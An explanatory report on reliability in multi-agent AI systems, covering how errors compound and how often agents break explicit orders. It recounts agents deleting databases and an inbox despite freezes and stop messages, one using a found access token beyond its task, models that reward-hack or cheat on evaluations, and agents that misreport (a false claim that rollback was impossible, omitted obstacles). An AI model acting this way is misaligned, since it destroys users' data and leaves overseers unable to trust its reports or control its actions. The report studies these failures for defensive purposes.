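# Reliability in multi-agent AI systems: ignored instructions and compounding errors

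## What multi-agent systems are and how their reliability is measured

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work on a shared task and exchange messages, files or results. Companies use these systems to write software, answer research questions and handle customer requests. Some have only two agents, while one that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described in November 2026 used 1,000 agents to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

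Two problems recur in these groups. An agent ignores a clear instruction, or several agents accept one agent's mistake and build on it. Researchers and developers disagree about the cause. Some attribute the problems to the language models themselves, some to the way designers organise the agents, and some to the training the models received.

### Agents, harnesses and contexts

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions and reading their results. The model only turns text into more text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, builds the model's input, runs any tool the model's output calls for (such as a file search or a test), adds the result to the input and calls the model again, until the job is done or it reaches a limit. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) count the harness as part of the agent in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Testing an agent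 therefore means testing the model and harness together, as Anthropic explains to developers in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A trace is the full record of one run, including every message, action and result.

A model's context is all the text available to it at a given step, and its size is limited. When space runs out, many harnesses replace the older parts with a summary, a process engineers call compaction. An instruction from those older parts then remains in the context only if the summary includes it.

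Suppose an online shop in Chicago stores order times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is several hours ahead of local time, so invoices for late-evening orders carry the next day's date. A developer gives this bug to four agents. The orchestrator reads the bug report and asks one worker to repair the code and another to write a test that would expose the bug. A reviewer then runs the test on the repaired code and accepts or rejects the repair. Each agent has its own context. The repair worker's context holds the orchestrator's brief, the files the worker has opened and the results of its commands. It includes the developer's original message only if the orchestrator copied it into the brief. Passing work or information from one agent to another is called a handoff.

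### Why people use several agents

A single agent could fix this bug, and often it should. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* reports that a team of agents uses three to ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process as text) as a single agent does for an equivalent task. Some engineering teams spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then found that better instructions to a single agent worked as well.

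Using several agents helps when the work splits into parts that can run in parallel, such as research on separate questions. It can also keep irrelevant text out of an agent's context. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-support agent that looks up an order while diagnosing a technical problem. The order history adds more than 2,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant text, and a model's answers can get worse as such text accumulates. A separate agent can read the history and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. Dividing tools among specialised agents also helps, because a model with twenty or more tools often picks the wrong one.

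Checking is the reason that matters most for reliability. A verifier is any agent, test or program that checks a result before the system accepts it, and it can do this without knowing the whole history of the work. The reviewer in the invoice team fits this definition well. Splitting the work between the two workers is harder to justify. Anthropic advises against giving a feature to one agent and its tests to another, because the agent that repairs the code already has the context needed for testing.

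### Topologies

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω), where A is the set of agents, E is the environment they all act in, C is the topology (which agents can send messages to which), and Ω is the policy that orchestrates the agents. A system with only one agent is a single-agent system, even if that agent rereads and criticises its own work.

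In the simplest one, the workers have no contact with each other, so they can't copy or catch each other's mistakes. Three agents each try to repair the invoice bug alone, and an aggregator, which may be an agent or a few lines of code, merges their results or picks one, sometimes by a vote.

The four-agent team described above is arranged as a star, with all communication passing through a central orchestrator. The orchestrator can check each result before another agent receives it, but it can also lose information that another agent needs. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes an automated code review in which one agent finds a security flaw that is relevant to another agent's analysis of the architecture. The second agent learns of the flaw only if the orchestrator recognises the connection and passes the finding on.

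In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next, so the reviewer at the end sees only what the agent just before it passed on. In an all-to-all topology, every agent can message every other. The test-writing worker could then ask the repair worker directly which time zone the database uses, but a wrong answer would spread as easily as a right one. A shared file or database that all the agents read and write has much the same effect.

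Kim and colleagues call the unconnected workers "independent", the star "centralised" and the all-to-all pattern "decentralised". They add a hybrid, in which an orchestrator directs workers who can also message each other. In their measurements, errors tended to spread more where no central agent checked the results. Real products mix these patterns. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, subagents return results to the agent that started them, while members of an "agent team" message each other directly.

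### Faults, errors and failures

Wang and colleagues distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech might all call "errors". Their definitions come from the engineering of dependable computers. A fault is a possible cause of an error, and an error is a deviation in the system's state. A failure occurs when the system does not deliver what it was supposed to.

Suppose the orchestrator misreads a comment in the code and concludes that the database stores local time. The misreading is the fault. The orchestrator writes the false statement into both briefs, and it carries over into the repaired code. The error consists of the false statement in the briefs and the resulting mistake in the code. If the shop keeps sending invoices with the wrong date, that is the failure. A reviewer who tests the repair on a real order from the database will see the wrong date and send the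 work back, which prevents the error from becoming a failure.

The reviewer in the example runs only the test it was given, and that test has the same flaw because the second worker wrote it from the same brief, with invented orders in local time. The repaired code therefore passes. Error propagation occurs when other agents reuse one agent's wrong output. Correlated errors are mistakes that several agents make together because they share a model, a context or a premise. Because of correlated errors, a second opinion may add little.

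What counts as a failure also depends on what the tester checks. A flight-booking agent may say at the end of its run that it has booked the flight, but Anthropic's guide to evaluation advises developers to check whether the reservation exists in the database. An agent can also complete the actions correctly but fail to give a correct final answer. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, each as a single agent, on long sequences of calls to simulated web services. Of the 219 failed runs analysed on the longest sequences, 169 left the services in the correct state and failed only because the final answer was wrong, incomplete or missing. Nearly all of these 169 runs came from two of the simulated services, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere.

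### Average success and consistency

A language model's output varies between runs, so an agent that fixes a bug today may fail to fix the same bug tomorrow. Testers therefore repeat each task. The average success rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. Consistency, written pass^k, is the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. As k increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

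If an agent has a 75% chance of completing a task on each attempt, its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. Across many tasks, pass^k is the average of pᵢ^k, where pᵢ is the success rate on task i, so it depends heavily on how the successes are spread across tasks. An agent that always solves one half of the tasks and never solves the other half has an average success rate of 50% and a pass^3 of 50%. An agent that solves every task half of the time has the same average but a pass^3 of 12.5%.

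*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, running each task twenty times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and passed all twenty attempts on 47.5% of tasks. For Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. The models are therefore nine points apart in average success but thirty points apart in how often they pass all twenty attempts. If Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would pass all twenty attempts on only about 0.03% of them. Its failures must therefore cluster in particular tasks, which makes them easier to plan around than Kimi-K3's more scattered failures.

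Wan and colleagues found a similar pattern with five attempts per task. Across the 19 models, the share of tasks solved at least once ranged only from 85.4% to 92.3%, while the share solved all five times ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. For coding agents, *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that scores drop by a factor of two to three when agents must succeed on all three attempts rather than at least one. Retries hide this weakness when failed attempts do no harm, but a failed attempt by an agent that issues refunds can cost money.

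*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency of outcome from consistency of trajectory (whether the agent takes similar actions each time) and of resources (whether it uses similar amounts of time and money). Two successful runs can still differ in trajectory or resources, and these differences matter to the people responsible for the system. For example, a system is harder to audit when its actions vary from run to run.

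### How errors compound

Errors can also compound within a single run. If a run needs n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and nothing corrects a mistake, the whole run succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, a ten-step run succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per step, a hundred-step run succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Solving pⁿ = 0.5 for n gives the length at which success falls to one half: n = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

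| Success per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success falls to one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the length of a feasible run as ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the accuracy per step and s is any target success rate. The paper draws an optimistic conclusion from this formula, because an improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps but makes the feasible run about ten times as long.

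The same rule applies to whole agents in a chain. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly calls it Lusser's law, after the rule for components in series, and calculates that a chain of ten agents that each succeed 98% of the time succeeds 81.7% of the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured a task's length by the time a human would need to do it. On one suite of research-engineering tasks, the results fitted a constant chance of failure per human minute, so each agent had a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord left open whether the same pattern holds for other suites.

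The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, that any error makes the whole task fail, and that no one checks the work. Real systems break all of these assumptions, so their actual reliability can be higher or lower than pⁿ.

If a check at each handoff catches and repairs a share v of the mistakes, the success rate per agent rises from p to p + (1 − p)v. With p at 98% and v at 90%, the success rate of O'Reilly's ten-agent chain rises from 81.7% to about 98%. This calculation assumes that the check's misses are independent of the worker's mistakes. The test in the invoice example would add almost nothing to v.

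Reliability also improves when agents can undo errors later. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repair, about one in ten runs avoids failure through 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of clearing the contamination, about six in ten do. The probabilities are illustrative, not measured, but the example shows how much depends on noticing an error soon after it enters.

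Dependence between errors can raise or lower the result. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that assigned a number to each word, then had them keep a running total as the words arrived one at a time. Most models did the first step almost perfectly, but within 15 turns even the best model in this test had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the record of the model's earlier answers, and the more they planted, the less accurate the later steps became. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reason at length before answering largely avoided the effect.

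Agents also do worse on some longer tasks than the formula predicts. In *Beyond pass@1*, a 2026 study of ten models, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 33.0%, but the model managed 22.2%. The study attributes such gaps to agents that persist in a mistake once they have made it. That may be only part of the cause. Another model, GLM-4.5 Air, stopped before finishing the first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones, so some of the difficulty was present from the start rather than building up over the run.

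Wan and colleagues found the opposite. The formula predicted a 41.4% success rate for sequences of twenty subtasks, based on the success rates for single subtasks, but the models achieved 74.4%. The grading accounts for some of this difference, because a run could pass without getting every intermediate result right. The rest probably reflects correlated outcomes, since a model that handles the early parts of a given service well tends to handle the later parts well too, which concentrates failures in a few runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, accordingly treats independent compounding as a useful baseline, not an established law. Runs tend either to go well or to fail completely, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict what triggers the failure.

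## Agents that broke explicit orders, and the experiments that explain why

In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database during a declared freeze on changes. In February 2026 another agent deleted a researcher's email after she had told it to ask first. Each case involved a single agent, but multi-agent systems are built from the same kind of agent. In those systems, other agents may build on an agent's output before anyone notices that it didn't follow its instructions.

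### A deleted database and a deleted inbox

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was trying out Replit's coding agent, which builds applications from descriptions in ordinary language. He had put the project under a "code and action freeze" and, according to SFist (2025), had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that the lost records covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

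The agent's account of the event was only partly accurate. When Lemkin questioned it, it said it had run commands without permission and had "panicked" when database queries returned nothing. It rated the damage at 95 out of 100, as Tom's Hardware reports. It also told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The rollback worked, according to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduces.

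It is still unknown why the model issued the command. Its explanation that it "panicked" doesn't settle the question, because a model asked to explain itself has no log of the computation behind the command and writes a plausible explanation from the text in its context. It is clearer why the command could succeed. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had reached the production database, which holds live data. The company's first fix was to separate the development and production databases automatically. It also improved its rollback system and began building a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. Before these changes, the freeze seems to have been only an instruction in the conversation that the software did not enforce.

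The second incident happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta. She used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer and takes orders through a chat app. She told it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (her posts, quoted in Willison, 2026). This had worked well on a small test inbox. The agent began running deletion commands on her real one, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Yue sent it four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, from a question about what it was doing to "STOP OPENCLAW". The commands continued, and she had to run to the computer to stop them.

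Yue attributed the failure to compaction, saying that her real inbox was so large that it filled the context and that the summary left out her order. That fits the contrast with the test inbox, but it doesn't explain why her stop messages failed, since she sent them during the deletions. The harness may have held them until the current run ended, or the model may have received them and continued anyway, and the screenshot is consistent with both.

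Another user suggested that standing instructions to be proactive had outweighed Yue's order, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Yue answered that she had already deleted all such instructions she could find, but might have missed one. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her order, it replied that it did and had violated it. Her question had just restated the order, though, so the reply is poor evidence that the order was still in the context when the agent began deleting emails.

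### Unclear orders and clear ones

In some incidents that look like disobedience, the agent violates an unstated expectation rather than an explicit order. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages and lost his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes, which he later recovered from Dropbox. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes the request as being about page numbers. A human assistant would have assumed that the files had to be kept.

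In a complaint from September 2026, a software developer described telling Claude Code to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The agent took a step to comply when it wrote a script to clear out an old test folder, adding a guard against following symbolic links, which are pointers from one folder to another. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the folder also contained 614 pointers of another type, called junctions, which the guard did not cover. The script followed the junctions into the working files and deleted 48,218 of them in 103 seconds, along with 7,332 files it was supposed to remove. The order was already clear, so firmer wording would have changed nothing, but a backup on another machine would have saved the files. These details rest on one person's Reddit post, which has since disappeared, as TechRadar's *'I broke something'* notes.

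*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) draws the same distinctions in a taxonomy of fifteen failure modes. It classifies ambiguous prompts, lost context and conflicting instructions as input failures, and breaking a constraint that is in the model's context as a reasoning failure. Researchers who read the records of failed team runs also list broken constraints separately. Vinay argues that engineers often mistake an unclear prompt for bad reasoning. The taxonomy involves no new experiments, but it is useful in practice because each kind of failure needs a different fix.

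*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, describes a test of how models handle incomplete orders. In the test, called NoisyToolBench, requests lacked a detail that a tool needed, and models tended to invent a plausible value instead of asking for the real one.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested how models perform when they receive instructions gradually. They took instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems, and cut each one into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the full instruction at the start.

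The rewording did not cause the drop, since models kept about 95% of their original performance when the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a list. The researchers also ran each conversation several times to compare a model's good and bad runs. Scores in the good runs fell by about 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models typically answered before they had all the requirements, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept those assumptions when later messages contradicted them.

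The result gives an orchestrator a reason to send each worker one complete brief. If requirements change halfway through a job, starting a new worker with a consolidated brief may be safer than sending the old one a correction.

### Orders that drop out of the context

Yue's first order was clear, but by her account the model no longer had it. Such losses are hard to notice because they produce no error message. Vinay observes that the system behaves as if the instruction had never existed, which looks to a user like a random change of goal.

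The longer a job runs, the more likely compaction is to lose an order, because an order dropped from one summary cannot return in the next. Its chance of surviving shrinks with each summary, much as a run's chance of success shrinks with each step. A short trial with a test inbox too small to fill the context does not trigger compaction, so it cannot show whether the order would survive.

OpenAI's 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details, such as why an earlier repair failed. In Codex, the company's coding agent, Astra can keep notes that carry over from one context to the next, so it doesn't have to summarize the same details repeatedly. But the notes preserve only what the model chose to write down. A harness can protect a standing rule more reliably by storing it outside the conversation and reinserting it after every compaction.

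### Orders that stay in the context and lose their effect

An agent can also break an order that is still in its context in full. One reason is the number of other orders it has to follow. Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* with a benchmark called IFScale. They asked 20 models to write a business report that included certain exact words, counted each word as one instruction, and raised the number of instructions from 10 to 500.

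At 500 instructions, the best model followed 68%, so it left out about 160 of the required words. The strongest reasoning models stayed close to perfect well past 100 instructions before declining, while weaker models did so much sooner. Models were also more likely to follow instructions that came early in the list. When there were many instructions, most errors were omitted words rather than variants of the required ones.

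The 500 instructions were simple, since each only required including a word, and they did not conflict. Real rules interact, which makes them harder to satisfy together. Albayaydh and colleagues cite TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark in which a model plans a trip of several days within limits such as budget and lodging. GPT-4 often met individual limits but produced a plan that met all of them only 0.6% of the time. Later reasoning models reached about 10%, and the best system reached about 65% by adding formal verifiers to check the plans. All of these models are now old, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. The size of the gain from outside checking should hold up better.

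Context length also matters. Albayaydh and colleagues report that web-browsing agents succeeded on 40–50% of tasks when the history was short, but on fewer than 10% of the same tasks when it was long, even though the necessary information was still in the context. In the traces, the agents had mostly lost track of the original goal or were repeating fruitless actions. Failure to find the information was a smaller problem. Coding agents in long conversations similarly reread files they had already processed and repeated tool calls that had already failed.

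These repetitions lengthen the context, and some of the added text is wrong. To separate the effect of errors from the effect of length, Sinha and colleagues also gave models in their running-total experiment a long history with no errors. Accuracy was still lower at the hundredth turn than at the first, so length alone did some harm. Planted errors lowered accuracy further, an effect they call self-conditioning. A model continues the text in its context, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

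Their task was arithmetic. If the effect carries over to rules, an agent that has acted without permission once is more likely to do so again, because its context now contains an example. The OpenClaw run would fit that pattern, since its commands went from searching a few messages at a time to clearing everything old. But one run can't establish the pattern, and the effect was largely absent in reasoning models doing arithmetic. A practical precaution is to restart the agent after a serious mistake, with a context that leaves out the faulty steps and restates the order.

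Orders can also conflict. An agent may receive text from the developer (the system message), the user, and tools such as a web search. Developers train models to prioritize these sources in that order, so that a command on a web page does not override the user. In *IHEval*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow this ranking, using 3,538 examples across nine tasks. Every model did markedly worse when instructions from different sources conflicted than when they agreed, and the best open-weight model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly.

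Some models have since become much better at one important part of this, resisting commands that attackers hide in material the agent reads. The security company Gray Swan tried 15 such attacks on models in late 2026. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that the attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

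The ranking of developer, user and tool instructions does not fully fit multi-agent systems. An orchestrator's brief usually reaches a worker as a user message, even though another model wrote it. The worker cannot reliably tell which parts repeat the user's wishes and which parts the orchestrator added. Besides ignoring valid orders, agents can also obey a bad instruction from another agent or from a person with no authority over them.

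### Training that rewards finishing the task

Training, as well as what is in the context, may explain why agents break orders. Developers train agents on many tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. If the grade depends only on the tests, an agent that breaks a rule and passes will score higher than one that follows the rule and reports that it is stuck. Training then reinforces breaking rules to pass. If this explanation is right, an agent can break an order stated clearly in its context when following that order would keep it from finishing the task.

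GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in mid-2026, is the best-documented example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave it more than 100 coding tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol broke the rules or exploited loopholes more often than any other public model METR had tested. METR normally estimates how long a task can be, measured by how long it takes a human, for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it. The estimate for Sol was about 11.3 hours if runs in which it broke the rules counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure a sound measure of the model's ability.

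OpenAI looked for the same tendency in ordinary work by rerunning its employees' real coding tasks with Sol. In about 1 in 400 tasks, the model did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. The rate was far higher than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI attributed this behaviour to "overeagerness to complete the task" and to the model reading instructions too permissively, treating whatever the user had not forbidden as allowed. In July the company also confirmed that GPT-5.6 had, in rare cases, deleted users' files without authorisation. It called these good-faith mistakes, according to Jucan (2026), in *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor*.

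A rate of 1 in 400 is low for one person with one agent, but in a system of 1,000 agents, each with a task of this kind, it would mean two or three such actions per round of work.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to tendencies of the model but doesn't trace them to a particular part of its training. Comparisons between models indirectly support the training explanation. For GPT-6 Astra, the successor to Sol, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised goal when a task is very hard or impossible. With production safeguards switched off, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Gray Swan measured a related behaviour, reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task it was set. Across 25 scenarios, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1%.

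Such wide gaps between capable models suggest that the behaviour is not an inevitable result of ability, and that developers can reduce it. The gaps don't show which change caused them, because companies alter many things from one model to the next.

### Stating a rule and acting on it

An agent can often recite the rule it broke after an incident. In April 2026, a coding agent in the editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, said that the agent had run into a problem with login credentials while working in a test environment, found an access token stored elsewhere, and used it to delete a storage volume at the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds. When asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had violated. According to HotHardware's *Claude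 AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, Crane wrote that both Cursor's system prompt and the project's own instructions prohibited such actions.

In the PocketOS case, the agent broke one clear rule, while another was worded too narrowly to cover the deletion. The agent quoted a rule against guessing, and by its own account it had guessed what the deletion would affect. It also quoted a rule that forbids destructive "git commands" (commands to the tool that tracks versions of code) unless the user asks for them. The deletion went through the hosting provider instead, so the rule's wording didn't cover it, though a careful person would have seen that its purpose did.

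Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," as quoted in The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*. The other causes support his conclusion. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* explains that the token gave far wider access than its purpose required, the provider asked for no confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the data. Any one of these could have been changed without changing the model.

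When a model recites a rule after breaking it, this shows only that it can connect the rule with the action once someone has pointed the action out. Research by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) bears more directly on what a model can recognise beforehand. In July 2026, during a routine cybersecurity test, some agents took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the conditions were deliberately permissive. The agents had internet access, and some safety filters were disabled. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, counts 19 such actions across 122 attempts. The actions did not succeed, and AISI knows of no harm. The paper does not establish how far the model had recognised that the people involved were real.

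AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, replayed the most serious case, which involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Telling the model that the person affected was real and had nothing to do with the test did not make it less likely to act. Yet when asked separately about the action, the same model often said it would be harmful. Missing information therefore cannot be the whole explanation, since the model could recognise the harm when asked but did not let that judgement govern its actions during the task.

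Newer Claude models misbehaved less in the replay, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so the improvement is harder to interpret. AISI found a similar gap when it tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that the model often noted the limits of its task and went past them anyway, but did so substantially less once researchers told it that anything not listed was off limits. This result is hard to reconcile with the 0% in OpenAI's own test of the same model, and a score from one set of scenarios evidently doesn't carry over to another. It also shows that clearer instructions still help when a model has already noticed the limit. An order that lists what is allowed and rules out everything else leaves less room for a permissive reading than a list of prohibitions does.

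### Obstacles missing from the report

The person who gave the order usually learns what happened from the agent's final report. Claude Code reported the September file deletion promptly and accurately, telling the developer to stop and read and saying that it had broken something. The Replit agent made a false claim about the rollback, and Lemkin lost time because he believed it. He told Fortune he would now challenge such a statement.

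Agents can also mislead by leaving something out. If an agent is asked to summarise five contracts, cannot open one, and delivers a summary of four without mentioning the fifth, every sentence may be true, but the reader will wrongly believe that the summary covers all five. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the company's two new models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls one evaluation of this kind "Blocker Deception".

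The same models scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. A model's actions can therefore improve while its reports get worse. The AI commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is sceptical even of the stable scores. The system card also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

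OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions, so clear instructions can fix at least part of the problem. The remaining omissions do more harm in a multi-agent system, because an orchestrator often sees a worker's report but not its trace. If the report doesn't mention the fifth contract, the orchestrator has no reason to look for it, and everything the other agents build on that report has the same gap. One safeguard is to make the worker fill in a fixed list with an entry for every file it was supposed to read, and have a program compare that list with the record of files it opened.

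## What the records of failed runs show

Researchers can find what an agent's report leaves out by reading the trace. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used traces to count the kinds of failure in 1,642 runs of multi-agent systems. They conclude that poor organisation matters more than weak models, but their counts only partly support this. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues followed 95 failed runs from the first error to the final failure.

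### Fourteen kinds of failure

The 1,642 runs come from seven open-source frameworks for building teams of agents. One, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents as chief executive, technology chief, programmer, reviewer and tester. Another, MetaGPT, arranges similar roles as an assembly line with written procedures. The tasks were programming, mathematics and general questions, and GPT-4o was the most common model. The frameworks failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. Not all of these rates come from the same tasks, so they don't show which framework is best.

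Six experts read 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They started without a list of categories and noted every kind of failure they saw until further traces added nothing new. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups. Three annotators then labelled the same traces separately, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round.

The annotators measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The annotators reached 0.88 in the final rounds, though Wang and colleagues point out that this exercise used only 15 traces. Human annotators reached 0.79 on two frameworks that had not been used to build the taxonomy.

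OpenAI's o1 language model labelled all 1,642 traces because reading them all by hand would have taken too long. Its labels matched the human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 74%, which is high because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so two annotators who usually answer "absent" will usually agree. The model missed about 23% of the failures that humans had found, and about one in six of the failures it reported were not in the human labels.

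| Group | Failure mode | Share of labelled failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating a finished step | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising that the task is complete | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting differently from the stated reasoning | 13.2% |
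| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

A single run can have several labels. The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all labelled failures, not of runs. The annotator found repeated steps in 96 of 100 ChatDev runs with the model Qwen2.5-Coder.

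In one trace from the first group, a maths problem left out a number needed for the answer. The assistant correctly explained that the problem couldn't be solved. The other agent replied with the same request to keep solving it, and they repeated this exchange for several turns. In another run, an agent that managed a phone service had the required username format but didn't send it to its supervisor. The supervisor didn't request it, and the logins kept failing.

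Verification failures often came from checks that were too shallow. ChatDev wrote a chess program that passed review because the code compiled, although no agent had tested it against the rules of chess. Cemri and colleagues found that many reviewing agents looked only for compilation errors or leftover "to do" comments, even when prompted to check thoroughly.

### Organisation or model

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models won't be enough to remove these failures, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if its structure is flawed. One of their examples is Wordle, a game in which players guess a five-letter word that changes every day. When they asked ChatDev for a standard version, the program used a fixed list of words. When they then asked for a version that chose a new word at random each day, without a fixed word bank, ChatDev wrote another fixed list and introduced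 new errors.

They attribute this to how ChatDev interprets specifications, but the prompts they publish suggest a more mixed explanation. ChatDev inserts the customer's task into the instructions of every role, including the programmer, the reviewer and the tester, so the order probably didn't get lost in a handoff. The programmer received the order and broke it, which suggests that the model was at fault. The reviewer also received it and let the program through. However, the reviewer's instructions dealt with bugs and code quality, and no agent had the specific job of comparing the program with the request, which is a flaw in the organisation. The order was also harder to follow than it looks, since a program without a word list has to get its words from somewhere else.

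The researchers then repaired ChatDev in two ways while keeping the same model. The agent playing the chief product officer had sometimes ended discussions before the team had dealt with all the constraints, so they rewrote the roles to let only a superior end a conversation. They also told the tester to look for edge cases specific to the task. Success on a set of programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. For the other repair, they added a check against the high-level goal and had the agents repeat the work until the chief technology officer confirmed that it satisfied every review, up to a maximum number of rounds. This raised success to 40.6%.

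These gains of 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points come from only 32 tasks. ChatDev solved 8 of them at first, 11 with the new roles and 13 with the new workflow, so chance could account for much of the difference. Even the best version failed on 19. On HumanEval, an established set of short programming problems, the better of the two repairs raised success only from 89.6% to 91.5%.

A larger experiment used 200 maths problems and repeated each setup six times. It separately tested two changes to the original two-agent team. One was a clearer prompt with a section for checking the answer, and the other was a new team with a solver, a coder and a verifier. With GPT-4, the clearer prompt raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%, while the new team reached 85.5%, which was not a statistically significant gain. With GPT-4o, both changes raised accuracy from about 84% to about 89%. The new team did not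 outperform the clearer prompt with either model.

Another 400 runs provide a fairer test of the claim. Cemri and colleagues ran each of two frameworks with each of two open-weight models, 100 times per pairing. The totals below add up their counts for all 14 failure modes.

| Framework | CodeLlama 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 801 | 293 |
| MetaGPT | 580 | 213 |

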